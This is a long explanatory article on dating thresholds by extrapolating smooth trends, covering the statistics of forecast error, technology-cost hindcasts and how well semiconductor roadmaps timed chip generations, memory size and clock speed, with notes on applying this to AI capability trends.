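# Using smooth trends to date known thresholds: semiconductor roadmaps, carbon budgets, aviation and what they imply for AI

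## How does a smooth trend give a date for a threshold?

Trend extrapolation means extending a curve that fits past data into the future. If the extended curve reaches a threshold, meaning a level that matters, the date when it first does so is the predicted crossing date. Engineers, climate scientists and aerospace forecasters have published such predictions for decades, and enough of those dates have now passed to compare them with what happened.

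Most of the record comes from three cases. The semiconductor industry published roadmaps that gave a date for each coming process node, which is a generation of chips with features about 0.7 times the size of the last. Climate scientists estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes 1.5°C, and compare that amount with yearly emissions to get a date. In aviation, forecasters drew a curve over the successive speed records of different kinds of craft and read off when one would reach orbital speed.

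People ask the same question about AI because several measures of it have also risen smoothly, and because developers and governments tie safeguards to stated levels of ability, which makes the crossing date the deadline for having those safeguards ready. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) estimates that training compute, the total computation used to build a model, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, adds a measure of what models can do, called the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes how forecasters get a date from such a series. They pick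 an indicator, estimate how fast it changes, and solve for the date it reaches the threshold.

### Steady growth

If a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm climbs in a straight line, and the wait until the crossing is a single division:

years to crossing = ln(threshold / present level) / ln(1 + annual growth)

A hypothetical quantity starts at 10 and grows 40% a year, about the pace of Moore's law for the number of transistors on a chip. It reaches a threshold of 100 in 6.8 years. A threshold of 200 would take another 2.1 years. If growth were 30% a year instead, the quantity would take 8.8 years to reach 100.

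At a given growth rate, doubling the threshold delays the date by the same number of years however high the threshold was. At 40% growth the delay is 2.1 years, whether the original threshold was 100 or a million. An error in the growth rate changes the wait in proportion to its length. If growth is 30% where the forecaster expected 40%, any wait becomes 28% longer, which adds two years to a wait of seven and more than five to a wait of twenty. Errors in the rate therefore matter more for distant thresholds. Vagueness about the threshold matters more when the trend is slow, because at 5% growth a factor of two in the threshold moves the date by 14 years.

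Some quantities, such as a test score with a maximum of 100%, cannot grow exponentially for long. For these, forecasters fit an S-shaped curve, as *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) does for AI benchmarks. The same division then works on the logarithm of the odds of success.

### Noise, and a growth rate nobody knows exactly

Real series do not rise smoothly, and the simplest model that allows for this is the random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the quantity rises by an average amount m, the drift, plus a random shock of typical size s. The shocks accumulate, so after a year with a negative shock the series continues from its lower position and does not tend to return to the old line.

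Let L be the distance to the threshold in logarithms. The average wait is then L/m, and the standard deviation of the crossing date is

√(s²L / m³)

Erwin Schrödinger derived this result in 1915 for drifting particles. A cosmology paper, *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017), gives the full distribution. In the invented example, L is 2.30 and m is 0.336 (the logarithm of 1.4). If s is 0.2, meaning that a year's logarithmic growth typically differs from the average by about 0.2, the spread of crossing dates is about 1.6 years. The distribution has a longer tail of late crossings than of early ones.

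That figure understates the uncertainty because it treats the drift as known. A forecaster has to estimate the drift, usually from a short record. With n past yearly changes, the estimate has a standard error of s/√n. In the example, five years of data give a standard error of 0.09, so true growth rates of 28% and 53% are both within one standard error of the measured 40%. The crossing would come in 9.3 years at 28% growth and in 5.4 years at 53%.

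Combining both sources of error, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, in logarithms, is

s²(τ + τ²/n)

The τ stands for shocks still to come, and the τ²/n for the error in the drift. Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, the drift error is the larger part. Dividing the typical error by m turns it, approximately, into years:

| Threshold (start 10, growth 40%, s = 0.2) | Expected wait | Spread if the drift were known | Spread with 20 years of data | Spread with 5 years of data |
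|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 years | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 13.7 years | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 20.5 years | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

In a random walk, the best estimate of the drift, or growth rate, is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them. The points in between help to measure the noise but add nothing to this estimate, so collecting more points within the same four years would not make it more precise.

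### What hindcasts found

Hindcasts can test whether real technologies behave like this. The forecaster uses only data up to a past date, then compares the forecast with what followed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran a large hindcast on the unit costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using yearly series of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas, of which two matter most. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The team dropped one of the six formulas because it fitted past data well but forecast badly, a common sign that a formula is too flexible. The other five produced 37,745 forecast errors.

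The team scored each forecast by the square root of its logarithmic error. The score started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. This means a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind, but the differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the differences between formulas. When dating a threshold, the choice of curve therefore matters much less than how erratic the particular series is.

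An example in the same paper shows how such errors make a date uncertain. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Coal power cost roughly 5 cents. The central projection falls below that price around 2022, but the range for 2030 still includes it.

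Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went a step further and asked whether the size of the errors was itself predictable. They swapped the fitted line for the random walk, which forecasts from the latest data point and was more accurate on average, especially at short range. Starting from 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall. Each forecast used only five yearly changes and reached up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the formula s²(τ + τ²/n). (Because five changes are also too few to measure s well, the full version multiplies this by (n − 1)/(n − 3), which is 2 here.)

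The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks come in runs and one year's surprise partly repeats in the next. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and found that a value of 0.63 reproduced the errors at almost every horizon. However, they chose that value to match the errors, and averaging the estimates from the individual technologies gave only 0.25, which the same data rejected. Despite the doubt about the parameter, the plain formula understates the typical error by a factor of about 1.4. Correcting for this in the invented example, with five years of data, widens the spread from 2.4 years to about 3.4.

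The paper also found that longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years it could test properly, so older data was still useful. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead showed signs of bias, with progress slower than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this. If the bias is real, thresholds that far off will tend to be crossed later than forecast.

They also found that technologies that improved faster were noisier, with s close to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in logarithms. This removes most of the advantage a steep trend seems to have. If the drift is known, the formula for the spread of dates gives about 3.7 years for a threshold expected in ten years when the technology improves at a rate of 0.05, and still about 2.5 years when it improves ten times as fast.

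Farmer and Lafond discarded 13 technologies whose costs showed no significant decline over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which grew more expensive. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which trends would later fail this test. The error rates therefore describe trends that, on the whole, continued, and someone who picks a promising trend today should expect somewhat larger errors. Both hindcasts also tested predictions of the cost on a given date, not the date on which a given cost would be reached. The spreads in years given here therefore come from a conversion that nobody has tested on the same scale.

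One forecast crossing can be checked against later prices. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival technology at a constant third of that price and estimated even odds that solar would undercut it by 2024. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost of $260 per kilowatt, or 26 cents per watt, for 2023. That is just under a third of the 2013 price even before adjusting for inflation, so solar had crossed the threshold by 2023. The forecast did well, but the error formula, which allows for runs of shocks, gives a spread of nearly eight years around the 2024 date, so many other crossing dates would also have been consistent with it.

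### Newer tests

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the exercise for Wright's law on 51 technologies. They gave the formula the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster has, and it still beat a plain time trend only slightly. The economist Devendra Sahal had observed in 1979 that Wright's law and a time trend give the same forecast if production grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially. Production did grow that way in nearly all of these series, which explains the small difference. However, an earlier test by Stephan Alberth had found Wright's law vastly superior, so the point is open to dispute.

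A trend over time can reliably date a threshold only while whatever drives the trend keeps growing. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind, at their current growth in deployment, would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. If the time trend continued, they estimate, solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, they get $12 to $15 for plausible levels of production.

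Extending a trend can cause a worse error with wind power. Turbine costs have fallen about 4% a year since 1980, but the remaining investment costs, such as installation and permits, have not fallen at all. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, and Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to level off near $35 per megawatt-hour. Someone who extended the past decline in total cost as a single exponential could name a year in which wind reaches $30, but their forecast, which treats the components separately, never falls that low.

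The method has nonetheless done well against its competitors. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used forecasting methods that had passed backtests on more than 50 technologies, and noted that most energy-economy models had overestimated the cost of renewables. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues in which experience curves, which include Wright's law, predicted energy costs better than experts did. The method can lose this advantage when it is applied badly. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgartner, Way and colleagues trace unreliable forecasts to overfitting, selective data and ad hoc assumptions.

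None of the formulas above accounts for a change in how progress is measured. Farmer and Lafond had this problem with television sets, whose quality rose so much that the cost of "one television" meant different things in different decades. The problem is worse for AI because the tests themselves get replaced. Costa compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both the first and the revised version of its time-horizon test. On a logarithmic scale, a step of 1 on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 on the new one (with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39). Taken at face value, this makes the doubling time for the same progress about a sixth shorter on the new version, which shifts every projected date for crossing a threshold. A threshold can also lie beyond the range of the test. The tasks that people have timed go up to about 30 hours, so a threshold of a month of work, for example,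 is out of range, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) judges it difficult to extend the measure further.

### Three kinds of threshold

The arithmetic so far has treated the threshold as an exact number. How safe that is depends on where the number comes from.

People choose some thresholds, such as the 1.5°C limit and the feature size of the next process node. In AI the clearest examples are round numbers of training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) checked a model of how many AI systems exceed 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside the model's 90% intervals. Some intervals were wide. For the lowest threshold in 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 systems and the count was 54. Once people agree on how to measure a chosen threshold, it adds no error of its own to the date. However, they can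 revise the threshold, and if they also control the trend, as chipmakers do, they can organize their work to meet the date.

Physics sets other thresholds. Orbital speed follows from the Earth's mass and the height of the orbit, so engineers could calculate it long before any vehicle came near it. All the uncertainty is then about the trend, including whether any machine will extend it to orbital speed, which past speed records cannot show.

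In the remaining cases, nobody knows where the threshold lies. Scientists can give only a range for the warming at which an ice sheet may begin an irreversible retreat, and no one knows the level of skill at which an AI system may become able to cause a new kind of harm. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and extends the trend, at 0.55 units a year, to a score of around 4.4 by October 2028. Dating an event from that trend also requires specifying the score at which the event would happen. If, in the invented example, the threshold lies anywhere between 30 and 300, then with growth of exactly 40% and no noise, the crossing comes between 3.3 and 10.1 years from now. Another decade of data on the trend would not narrow that window.

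## How well did semiconductor roadmaps time new chip generations?

The semiconductor roadmaps, which began in 1992, grew out of two forecasts by Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chipmaker Intel. Moore forecast the number of components on a chip but did not predict when any generation would arrive.

### From Moore's forecasts to an industry schedule

Moore's first forecast, in 1965, started from cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads its cost over more of them. But a crowded chip is more likely to contain a defect and end up as scrap, so at any time a certain number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore plotted this number for the previous seven years, saw that it was doubling every year, and extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975. The economist Kenneth Flamm points out that this forecast did not depend on shrinking the features on a chip (Flamm (2004), in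 *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*). Moore thought manufacturers could build such a chip with 1965 feature sizes by making it large.

They ended up making the features smaller. In 1975 Moore split the growth since 1960, about 65,000-fold, into a factor of 32 from finer features, 20 from larger chips and 100 from "cleverness", meaning better use of the space. He expected the first two to continue at the same pace but thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore revised his forecast, predicting that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Memory chips then beat the revised forecast, and engineers and the press settled on a doubling every 18 months.

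"Moore's law" has meant at least three different growth rates, and some of its reputation for accuracy comes from people quoting whichever one fits. Moore was also selective with the data. The 1975 graph shows no chips from 1965 to 1968, and Moore explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the potential limit.

The dated schedule came out of a trade rivalry. Japan overtook the United States in chip sales in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) gives an account from inside SEMATECH. In April 1991, nearly 100 specialists met at a government-sponsored workshop to ask whether the country could make chips with 0.12-micrometre (120-nanometre) features by 2000, about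 one generation ahead of existing forecasts. They produced a dated plan called MicroTech 2000. The industry broadly agreed that it could go faster but doubted that it would pay to do so.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, took over the work, with Moore as chair. In November 1992 about 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas, to set out what each of the next five chip generations would need, up to 2007. Almost 300 attended the meeting for the 1994 edition, which extended to 2010. Both editions spaced the generations three years apart, the historical pace. Many experts told the 1994 organizers that the industry would struggle to keep this up. But nobody could agree on how progress would slow, so the organizers assumed the pace would continue.

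After a third American edition in 1997, the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the national roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. Industry groups in all five regions jointly sponsored the ITRS (2001) edition.

### What counted as reaching a node

By definition, a new node shrinks features to 0.7 times their previous size, which roughly halves each component's area. The roadmap committee measured feature size by the half-pitch, half the distance between neighbouring lines on a chip. It used the half-pitch of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, because DRAM had the most closely spaced lines in the industry.

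ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) dates a node to the year when a factory using production equipment first ships more than 10,000 chips a month, provided that a second company starts production within three months. One firm's pilot line or press release therefore could not set the date. The committee had added the second-company requirement in its 2000 update, and in 2003 it added the explicit condition that customers must have approved the product.

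The earlier editions used looser tests. The 1992 roadmap's dates are for the start of production, and the 1994 edition's are for the first shipment of a memory chip. Both events come before a factory reaches 10,000 chips a month, so if an early edition named the right year by the 2003 test, its own milestone probably arrived somewhat sooner than forecast.

### The first forecasts were too late

| Feature size (nm) | MicroTech 2000 (1991) | 1992 roadmap | 1994 edition | Volume production |
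|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 | 1996 | 1998 | 1998 | 1998 |
| 180 | 1998 | 2001 | 2001 | 2000 |
| 130 (120 in the 1991 and 1992 plans) | 2000 | 2004 | 2004 | 2002 |
| 100 | – | 2007 | 2007 | 2003 or 2004 |
| 70 | – | – | 2010 | 2006 or 2007 |

Memory makers gave ITRS the first four production dates in 2003. The last two are estimates based on memory-cell sizes in later editions.

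The 1992 roadmap dated 250 nm correctly but put 180 nm one year too late, the next node two years too late and 100 nm three or four years too late. The error grew because the roadmap spaced generations three years apart, while the industry was introducing one every two years. Kahng (2002) shows a chart from the 2001 edition in which features shrink to 0.7 times their size every three years in the 1994 roadmap and every two years in practice. The error had stopped growing by 70 nm because the industry had slowed to about the roadmap's pace.

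The MicroTech planners made the opposite error, dating every node two years too early, partly because their plan aimed at engineering samples and early production. But the intervals between their dates, three years and then two and two, exactly match those in the production record. The planners, who had set out to speed the industry up, therefore forecast its pace better than those who extended the historical trend, although four dates are too few to rule out luck.

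The recorded production dates have changed. Flamm, writing before the 2003 revision, dated 250 nm production to a year ahead of the 1994 schedule, 180 nm to two years after that and 130 nm to 2001. These dates are each a year earlier than those in the table, and they make the 1992 roadmap's predictions one, two and three years too late. With either set of dates, the roadmap's errors were in the same direction and grew at the same rate.

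This uncertainty about past dates caused the next mistake. The 1999 edition had placed 130 nm in 2002. In the 2000 update, also titled *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the committee decided that the two-year pace would continue for another step and moved the node to 2001. The 2001 edition kept that date. In 2003 the memory makers supplied figures based on customer-approved production, which showed that 250, 180 and 130 nm had each arrived a year later than the committee had thought, so the 1999 edition's date for 130 nm had been correct. The committee had the two-year spacing right but had started counting from the wrong year, and as a result the 2001 edition's date was a year too early for a node that was already close to production.

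The older date was correct partly by luck, because two errors cancelled out. In 1999 the committee believed 180 nm was already in production, which was a year too early, and then allowed three years for the next step, which was a year too long. Something similar happened with the 90 nm node. The 2001 edition placed it in 2004, three years after a 130 nm date that was a year too early, and memory makers did reach 90 nm in about 2004. Scoring single dates can therefore make a forecast look better than its reasoning was.

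### The 2003 dates held for thirteen years

In 2003 the committee had new evidence of two-year steps and noted that they might continue, but it still forecast three-year steps from 2004 on, as the 2001 edition had. Half-pitch had been shrinking by about 16% a year since 1995, and the committee expected the rate to return to its long-run average of about 11%.

We can check this against later editions. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* lists the area of a memory cell that each edition gave for its own year. This area is 8 times the half-pitch squared for older cell layouts and 6 times for newer ones, so we can calculate the half-pitch from it. For example, the 2011 edition gives 0.00778 square micrometres. Dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives 36 nm. The same calculation gives about 80 nm for 2005, 63 to 68 nm for 2007 (depending on the layout), 50 nm for 2009, 28 nm for 2013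 and 21 nm for 2017. Interpolating between these years gives the approximate dates in the third column below.

| Node (nm) | Forecast in 2003 | Memory half-pitch reached it | Two-year steps from 2002 | Intel process with that name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2004 | 2004 | 2004 | 2004 |
| 65 | 2007 | 2007 | 2006 | 2006 |
| 45 | 2010 | 2010 | 2008 | 2008 |
| 32 | 2013 | 2012 | 2010 | 2010 |
| 22 | 2016 | 2016 | 2012 | 2012 |

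Every forecast was within about a year of the actual date, including the one for 22 nm, which was made thirteen years ahead. Someone who extended the latest trend in 2003 would have expected 22 nm to arrive four years earlier than it did.

This is more accurate than expected from an ordinary technology trend. If half-pitch had been as noisy as Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts imply for a technology improving at this rate, the crossing dates for a node expected in ten years would have a spread of about three years, even for a forecaster who knew the true average pace. The comparison is rough because Farmer and Lafond used cost data and five nodes on one curve are not five independent tests.

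The committee's preference for the long-run pace also agrees with the finding that longer records gave better forecasts. But the 1992 roadmap used the same three-year pace for the same reason, and its dates were too late. The industry took 21 years to go through eight nodes, from 350 nm in 1995 to 22 nm in 2016, or about 2.6 years each. Three-year steps would have put 22 nm in 2019, three years too late. The 2003 forecast did better partly because it started after the fast period had ended.

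One weakness of this evidence is that the roadmap's own editors supplied the outcomes. The cell sizes are their estimates for the year of publication, and nobody checked them against the 10,000-chip test, as the memory makers' data allowed in 2003. Allan (2010) reported in March that the memory half-pitch trend was unchanged from the 2007 and 2008 editions, which could mean either that the forecast was holding or that nobody had looked hard enough to revise it. The third column could be off by a year, but the four-year error needed to fit the two-year trend at 22 nm is much less likely.

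### Node names stopped matching the measurement

According to the dates in Kyu, Intel introduced processes called 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22 nm in exactly the years that two-year steps predict, so the last two columns of the table match. Judged by product names, the extrapolation that failed for memory half-pitch was right every time, and the 2003 roadmap's dates were up to four years too late.

By 2003, the names had already stopped matching the half-pitch. Several makers of logic chips, such as processors, announced "90 nm" production that year, although the half-pitch of the metal lines on their chips was 110 to 120 nm. When the committee asked, it learned that the companies were averaging the half-pitch with the length of the transistor's gate, which was much shorter. The roadmap's 2003 figures, 120 nm for the half-pitch and 65 nm for the gate length, average 92.5 nm. ITRS responded by relabelling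 its nodes "hp90", "hp65" and so on, with "hp" standing for half-pitch, but companies went on naming their processes as they liked.

Logic also shrank faster than the 2003 schedule for a time. That schedule gave logic a half-pitch of 54 nm in 2010. According to Allan, logic was by then due to match memory at 45 nm that year, about a year and a half ahead of schedule, and the roadmap had extended its two-year steps to 2013. The faster pace did not last. The trade site EDACafe (2020) quotes the ITRS's successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, as giving the most advanced logic chips of 2020 a minimum metal pitch of 36 nm, which makes them 18 nm chips by the original definition. The 2003 forecast was still about right seventeen years later, since it had logic at 21 nm in 2018, and another year or so at its pace gives 18 nm in 2019.

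Manufacturers sold those chips as "5 nm", but a half-pitch of 5 nm would arrive in about 2029 on the 2003 schedule. Using the label instead of the half-pitch therefore moves the date by nine years, far more than any forecasting error in either table. A bet on when "5 nm" would arrive could not have been settled without a written definition of the term.

### Why the dates held as well as they did

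A company had strong financial reasons not to fall behind the schedule. Flamm breaks the cost of a component into the cost of processing a given area of silicon, the area of the chip and the number of components on it. Processing cost per usable area stayed roughly constant for years, because better yields and larger wafers made up for dearer equipment. Each node halved the area per component, so it also halved the cost. With a new node every three years, that is a fall of 21% a year, and with one every two years it is 29%. A manufacturer one year behind its rivals would therefore pay about 26% more per component at the slower pace and 41% more at the faster one. (Actual memory prices fell faster still, by about 30% a year from 1974 to 1995, because designers also found ways to fit each memory cell into less space.)

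Falling behind competitors was hard to survive in memory chips, because buyers could swap one company's chips for another's and chose mostly on price. In the late 1970s, American firms tried to move ahead of the usual pace by building features meant for the following generation into their 64-kilobit memory chips, and ran into delays. In earlier years the whole generation might have been delayed with them, but Japanese firms, which had simply improved their previous design, reached the market almost two years before most of the Americans and took it over.

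But no company could reach a node alone. A new generation needs new equipment, materials and design tools from many suppliers at the same time, and a supplier that is ready two years early has nobody to sell to. The roadmap gave them all the same target year. In 2005 it had 1,288 contributors, according to a count reproduced by the Japanese roadmap committee (STRJ 2012), including 677 from chipmakers, 263 from suppliers of equipment and materials, and 274 from consortia, research institutes and universities. SEMATECH organized its research programmes around the roadmap, and Spencer and Seidel report that the US government used it to help decide what to fund.

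The committee started with a top-level table of half-pitch and other characteristics for each year. Working groups then calculated what these targets required of each part of the process, such as the patterning of lines or the thickness of an insulating layer. They could do this years ahead because Robert Dennard had shown in 1974 how a transistor's voltage, current and speed should change as its dimensions shrink. The groups coloured each requirement white if manufacturers had a solution, yellow if they knew of one that was not yet ready for production, and red if nobody knew how to meet it. Engineers called a row of red boxes the "red brick wall".

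Researchers could see from the colours where to work and how long they had. The 2001 edition put the wall for memory-cell size in 2013, twelve years away. Researchers had a solution by 2007, a radically different transistor structure, and manufacturers cleared the wall in 2013, which Kyu describes as barely in time. In the 2017 roadmap, the corresponding wall was only four years away. Breakthroughs had typically taken 12 to 15 years from search to mass production, so the later dates had much weaker support than the earlier ones.

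The roadmap had no power to enforce its schedule. It assigned no budgets and deliberately avoided picking a preferred technology. The committee wrote in the 2003 edition that companies often treated its figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule, and that this competition quickly made many parts of the roadmap obsolete. This helps explain why nearly all the early errors were predicted dates that turned out to be too late. When every company tries to beat a published date, the first to get there tends to arrive before it.

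### Prophecy or management tool?

Many people have concluded that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie discussed it as one in the 1990s. Flamm suggests that up to the 1980s it was a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Each company expected its competitors to bring out new technology on the Moore's law timetable and so had to do the same, even if a slower pace for everyone would have been more profitable. The roadmap later turned this shared expectation into explicit coordination.

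Companies planning around Moore's forecast cannot explain why it held for its first decade. By 1975 the forecast had been right for ten years, and Moore recalled that he did not think anybody was planning a business around it then.

*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) puts more weight on deliberate management, describing Moore's law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps to control the direction and pace of everyone's work. Lécuyer credits their management of the roadmaps with helping Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

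The two accounts overlap, since a manager who wants a prophecy to fulfil itself has to get people to believe it. They differ over who set the pace, and the roadmap's mistakes give some evidence on this. The 1994 edition forecast a new node every three years, but nodes arrived faster in the late 1990s, so belief in the published dates was not enough to set the pace. The 1999 edition called for a return to three years, and Flamm notes that the industry ignored it. Companies evidently followed the roadmap when it helped them keep up with rivals, and moved faster than it when they saw a chance to get ahead.

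Lécuyer's account explains the acceleration better, because SEMATECH adopted a new long-range plan in 1992 to shorten the time between generations. It fits the memory dates less well, because those came from memory makers, many of them Japanese and Korean, whom a processor maker could influence only indirectly. Flamm adds that growing competition from Korea and Taiwan would have pushed American companies to move faster anyway. He doubts that anyone can separate the effect of coordination from the effect of the announcement itself, which may have sped up the cycle by persuading suppliers that it was about to speed up.

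The cause of the slowdown after 2004 is just as hard to identify. Memory moved to three-year steps as the committee had forecast, and the forecast may have contributed. But the cost of a factory was also doubling about every four years, reaching $14 billion by 2015, and fewer and fewer companies could afford each new node. Logic makers kept to two-year steps for several more years despite the slower schedule in the 2003 edition, so the roadmap probably did not slow memory by itself.

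Flamm nonetheless saw a risk in competitors from all over the world meeting to agree on the pace of their research, since they could use the same coordination to delay a date as to bring it forward. He thought governments might one day have to decide where cooperation ended and collusion began. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, he later found that price declines did slow for memory chips, custom chips from contract manufacturers and Intel's processors, though the evidence on Intel is mixed.

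## Why did the same roadmaps miss clock speed, memory size and new machinery?

The 1992 roadmap forecast 100 nm features and 16-gigabit memory chips for 2007. The features arrived three or four years early, but the 2003 edition of the ITRS forecast that memory chips in volume production in 2007 would hold only 2 gigabits, and it moved 16-gigabit chips back to 2015. The roadmaps' forecasts of processor speed and new production machinery were even further off.

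### Memory chips stayed small

| Memory chip | 1992 roadmap | 2003 edition, introduction | 2003 edition, volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 2001 | – | 2003 |
| 4 gigabits | 2004 | 2003 or earlier | 2008 |
| 16 gigabits | 2007 | 2007 | 2015 |

Part of the gap comes from how a chip's arrival is defined. "Introduction" refers to the most advanced chip of its day, the kind companies first show at conferences. By that definition, the 2003 edition still projected 16 gigabits on schedule in 2007, on a huge chip of 662 mm². Spencer and Seidel explain that the columns of the 1992 table mark the start of production, but that some entries describe a generation at maturity.

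The rest of the gap comes from the other things capacity depends on. The number of bits on a chip is the chip's area, times the share of it that memory cells fill, divided by the area of one cell. Engineers state the cell's area in squares one half-pitch wide, which lets them compare designs across generations.

The chip in the 1992 roadmap had an area of 1,000 mm² and 100 nm features. That allows 5.8 squares, each one feature wide, for every bit, counting the parts of the chip that hold no cells. The 2003 edition's chip for 2007 had a much looser layout, with 10.7 squares per bit, but its features were 65 nm, so each square was less than half the size. As a result, it fitted about 29% more bits into each square millimetre than the chip in the 1992 roadmap. It held an eighth as many bits in total because its area was only 97 mm², about a tenth as large.

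The largest error was in chip area, which the 1992 roadmap had extrapolated along with everything else. It projected that memory chips would grow from 132 mm² in 1992 to 1,000 mm² in 2007, or about 14% a year. The chips that companies showed at conferences had been growing by about 12% a year. Larger chips were physically possible, but there was no good commercial reason to make them. Smaller chips were cheaper because more of them fit on each slice of silicon. Large chips were also getting harder to print. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the silicon one area, or field, at a time, and keeping the field large while the features shrank was raising costs dramatically. The 2003 edition therefore capped production memory chips at 140 mm², so that four would fit in a field.

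Cell design fell behind schedule for technical reasons. Each cell stores its bit as charge, and the minimum charge it needs is hard to hold in a smaller space. In 2001 the committee expected a six-square cell in 2003 and a four-square cell in 2011. Two years later it moved the six-square cell to 2008 and replaced the four-square cell with a five-square one planned for 2016. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition Executive Summary* (2013) still listed the four-square cell among future challenges.

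The 1994 roadmap, which extended the same trends by another generation, did worse. According to the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, the roadmap projected a 64-gigabit memory chip by 2010. The 2003 edition of the roadmap projected volume production of only 32-gigabit chips by 2018, the last year it covered.

Processors developed a similar gap between the transistor density that line widths allowed and the density that products reached. ITRS's *System Drivers Summary* (2013) reports that lithography kept to the roadmap at least until 2013, but that since 2007 transistor density in actual products had grown by a factor of only 1.6 per generation, instead of doubling. After three generations, that gives about four times the original density, when the line widths alone would suggest eight.

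### Clock speed ran into a limit on heat

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and for decades smaller transistors allowed a faster clock at no cost in power. Robert Dennard's 1974 rules explain why. Iwai (2009) sets them out for a generation in which every dimension, and the supply voltage, shrinks to 0.7 of its old value. Each transistor then stores 0.7 times as much charge per volt and switches in 0.7 times the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area. The power that a chip uses in switching is proportional to

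clock frequency × number of transistors × capacitance × voltage²

which changes by 1.43 × 2.04 × 0.7 × 0.49, or almost exactly 1. The new chip has twice the transistors and a clock that is 43% faster, and it gets no hotter.

All of this relies on the voltage falling, which could not continue indefinitely. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but some current leaks through even when it is off. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* explains that this leakage rises sharply as designers lower the threshold, so they had to leave it roughly where it was. A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, so cutting the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes the transistor slower. If designers instead hold the supply voltage constant and still speed up the clock, then according to the formula, power doubles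 with each generation. After three generations, the same area of silicon produces more than eight times the heat.

The roadmaps were slow to reflect this. Until the 2000 edition, the committee assumed that clock speed would double with each generation, or grow 41% a year at two years per generation. About half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from faster transistors. The other half came from dividing the processor's work into shorter steps, and by 2001 the committee knew that little more could be gained this way. It cut the assumed growth to about 17% a year, still expecting clock speed to rise as fast as transistor speed. The figures below for the 2001 edition come from Kahng. Those for the 2007 edition are calculated from its starting value and its growth rate of about 8% a year.

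| Year | 2001 edition (GHz) | 2003 edition (GHz) | 2007 edition (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 7.5 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.4 |

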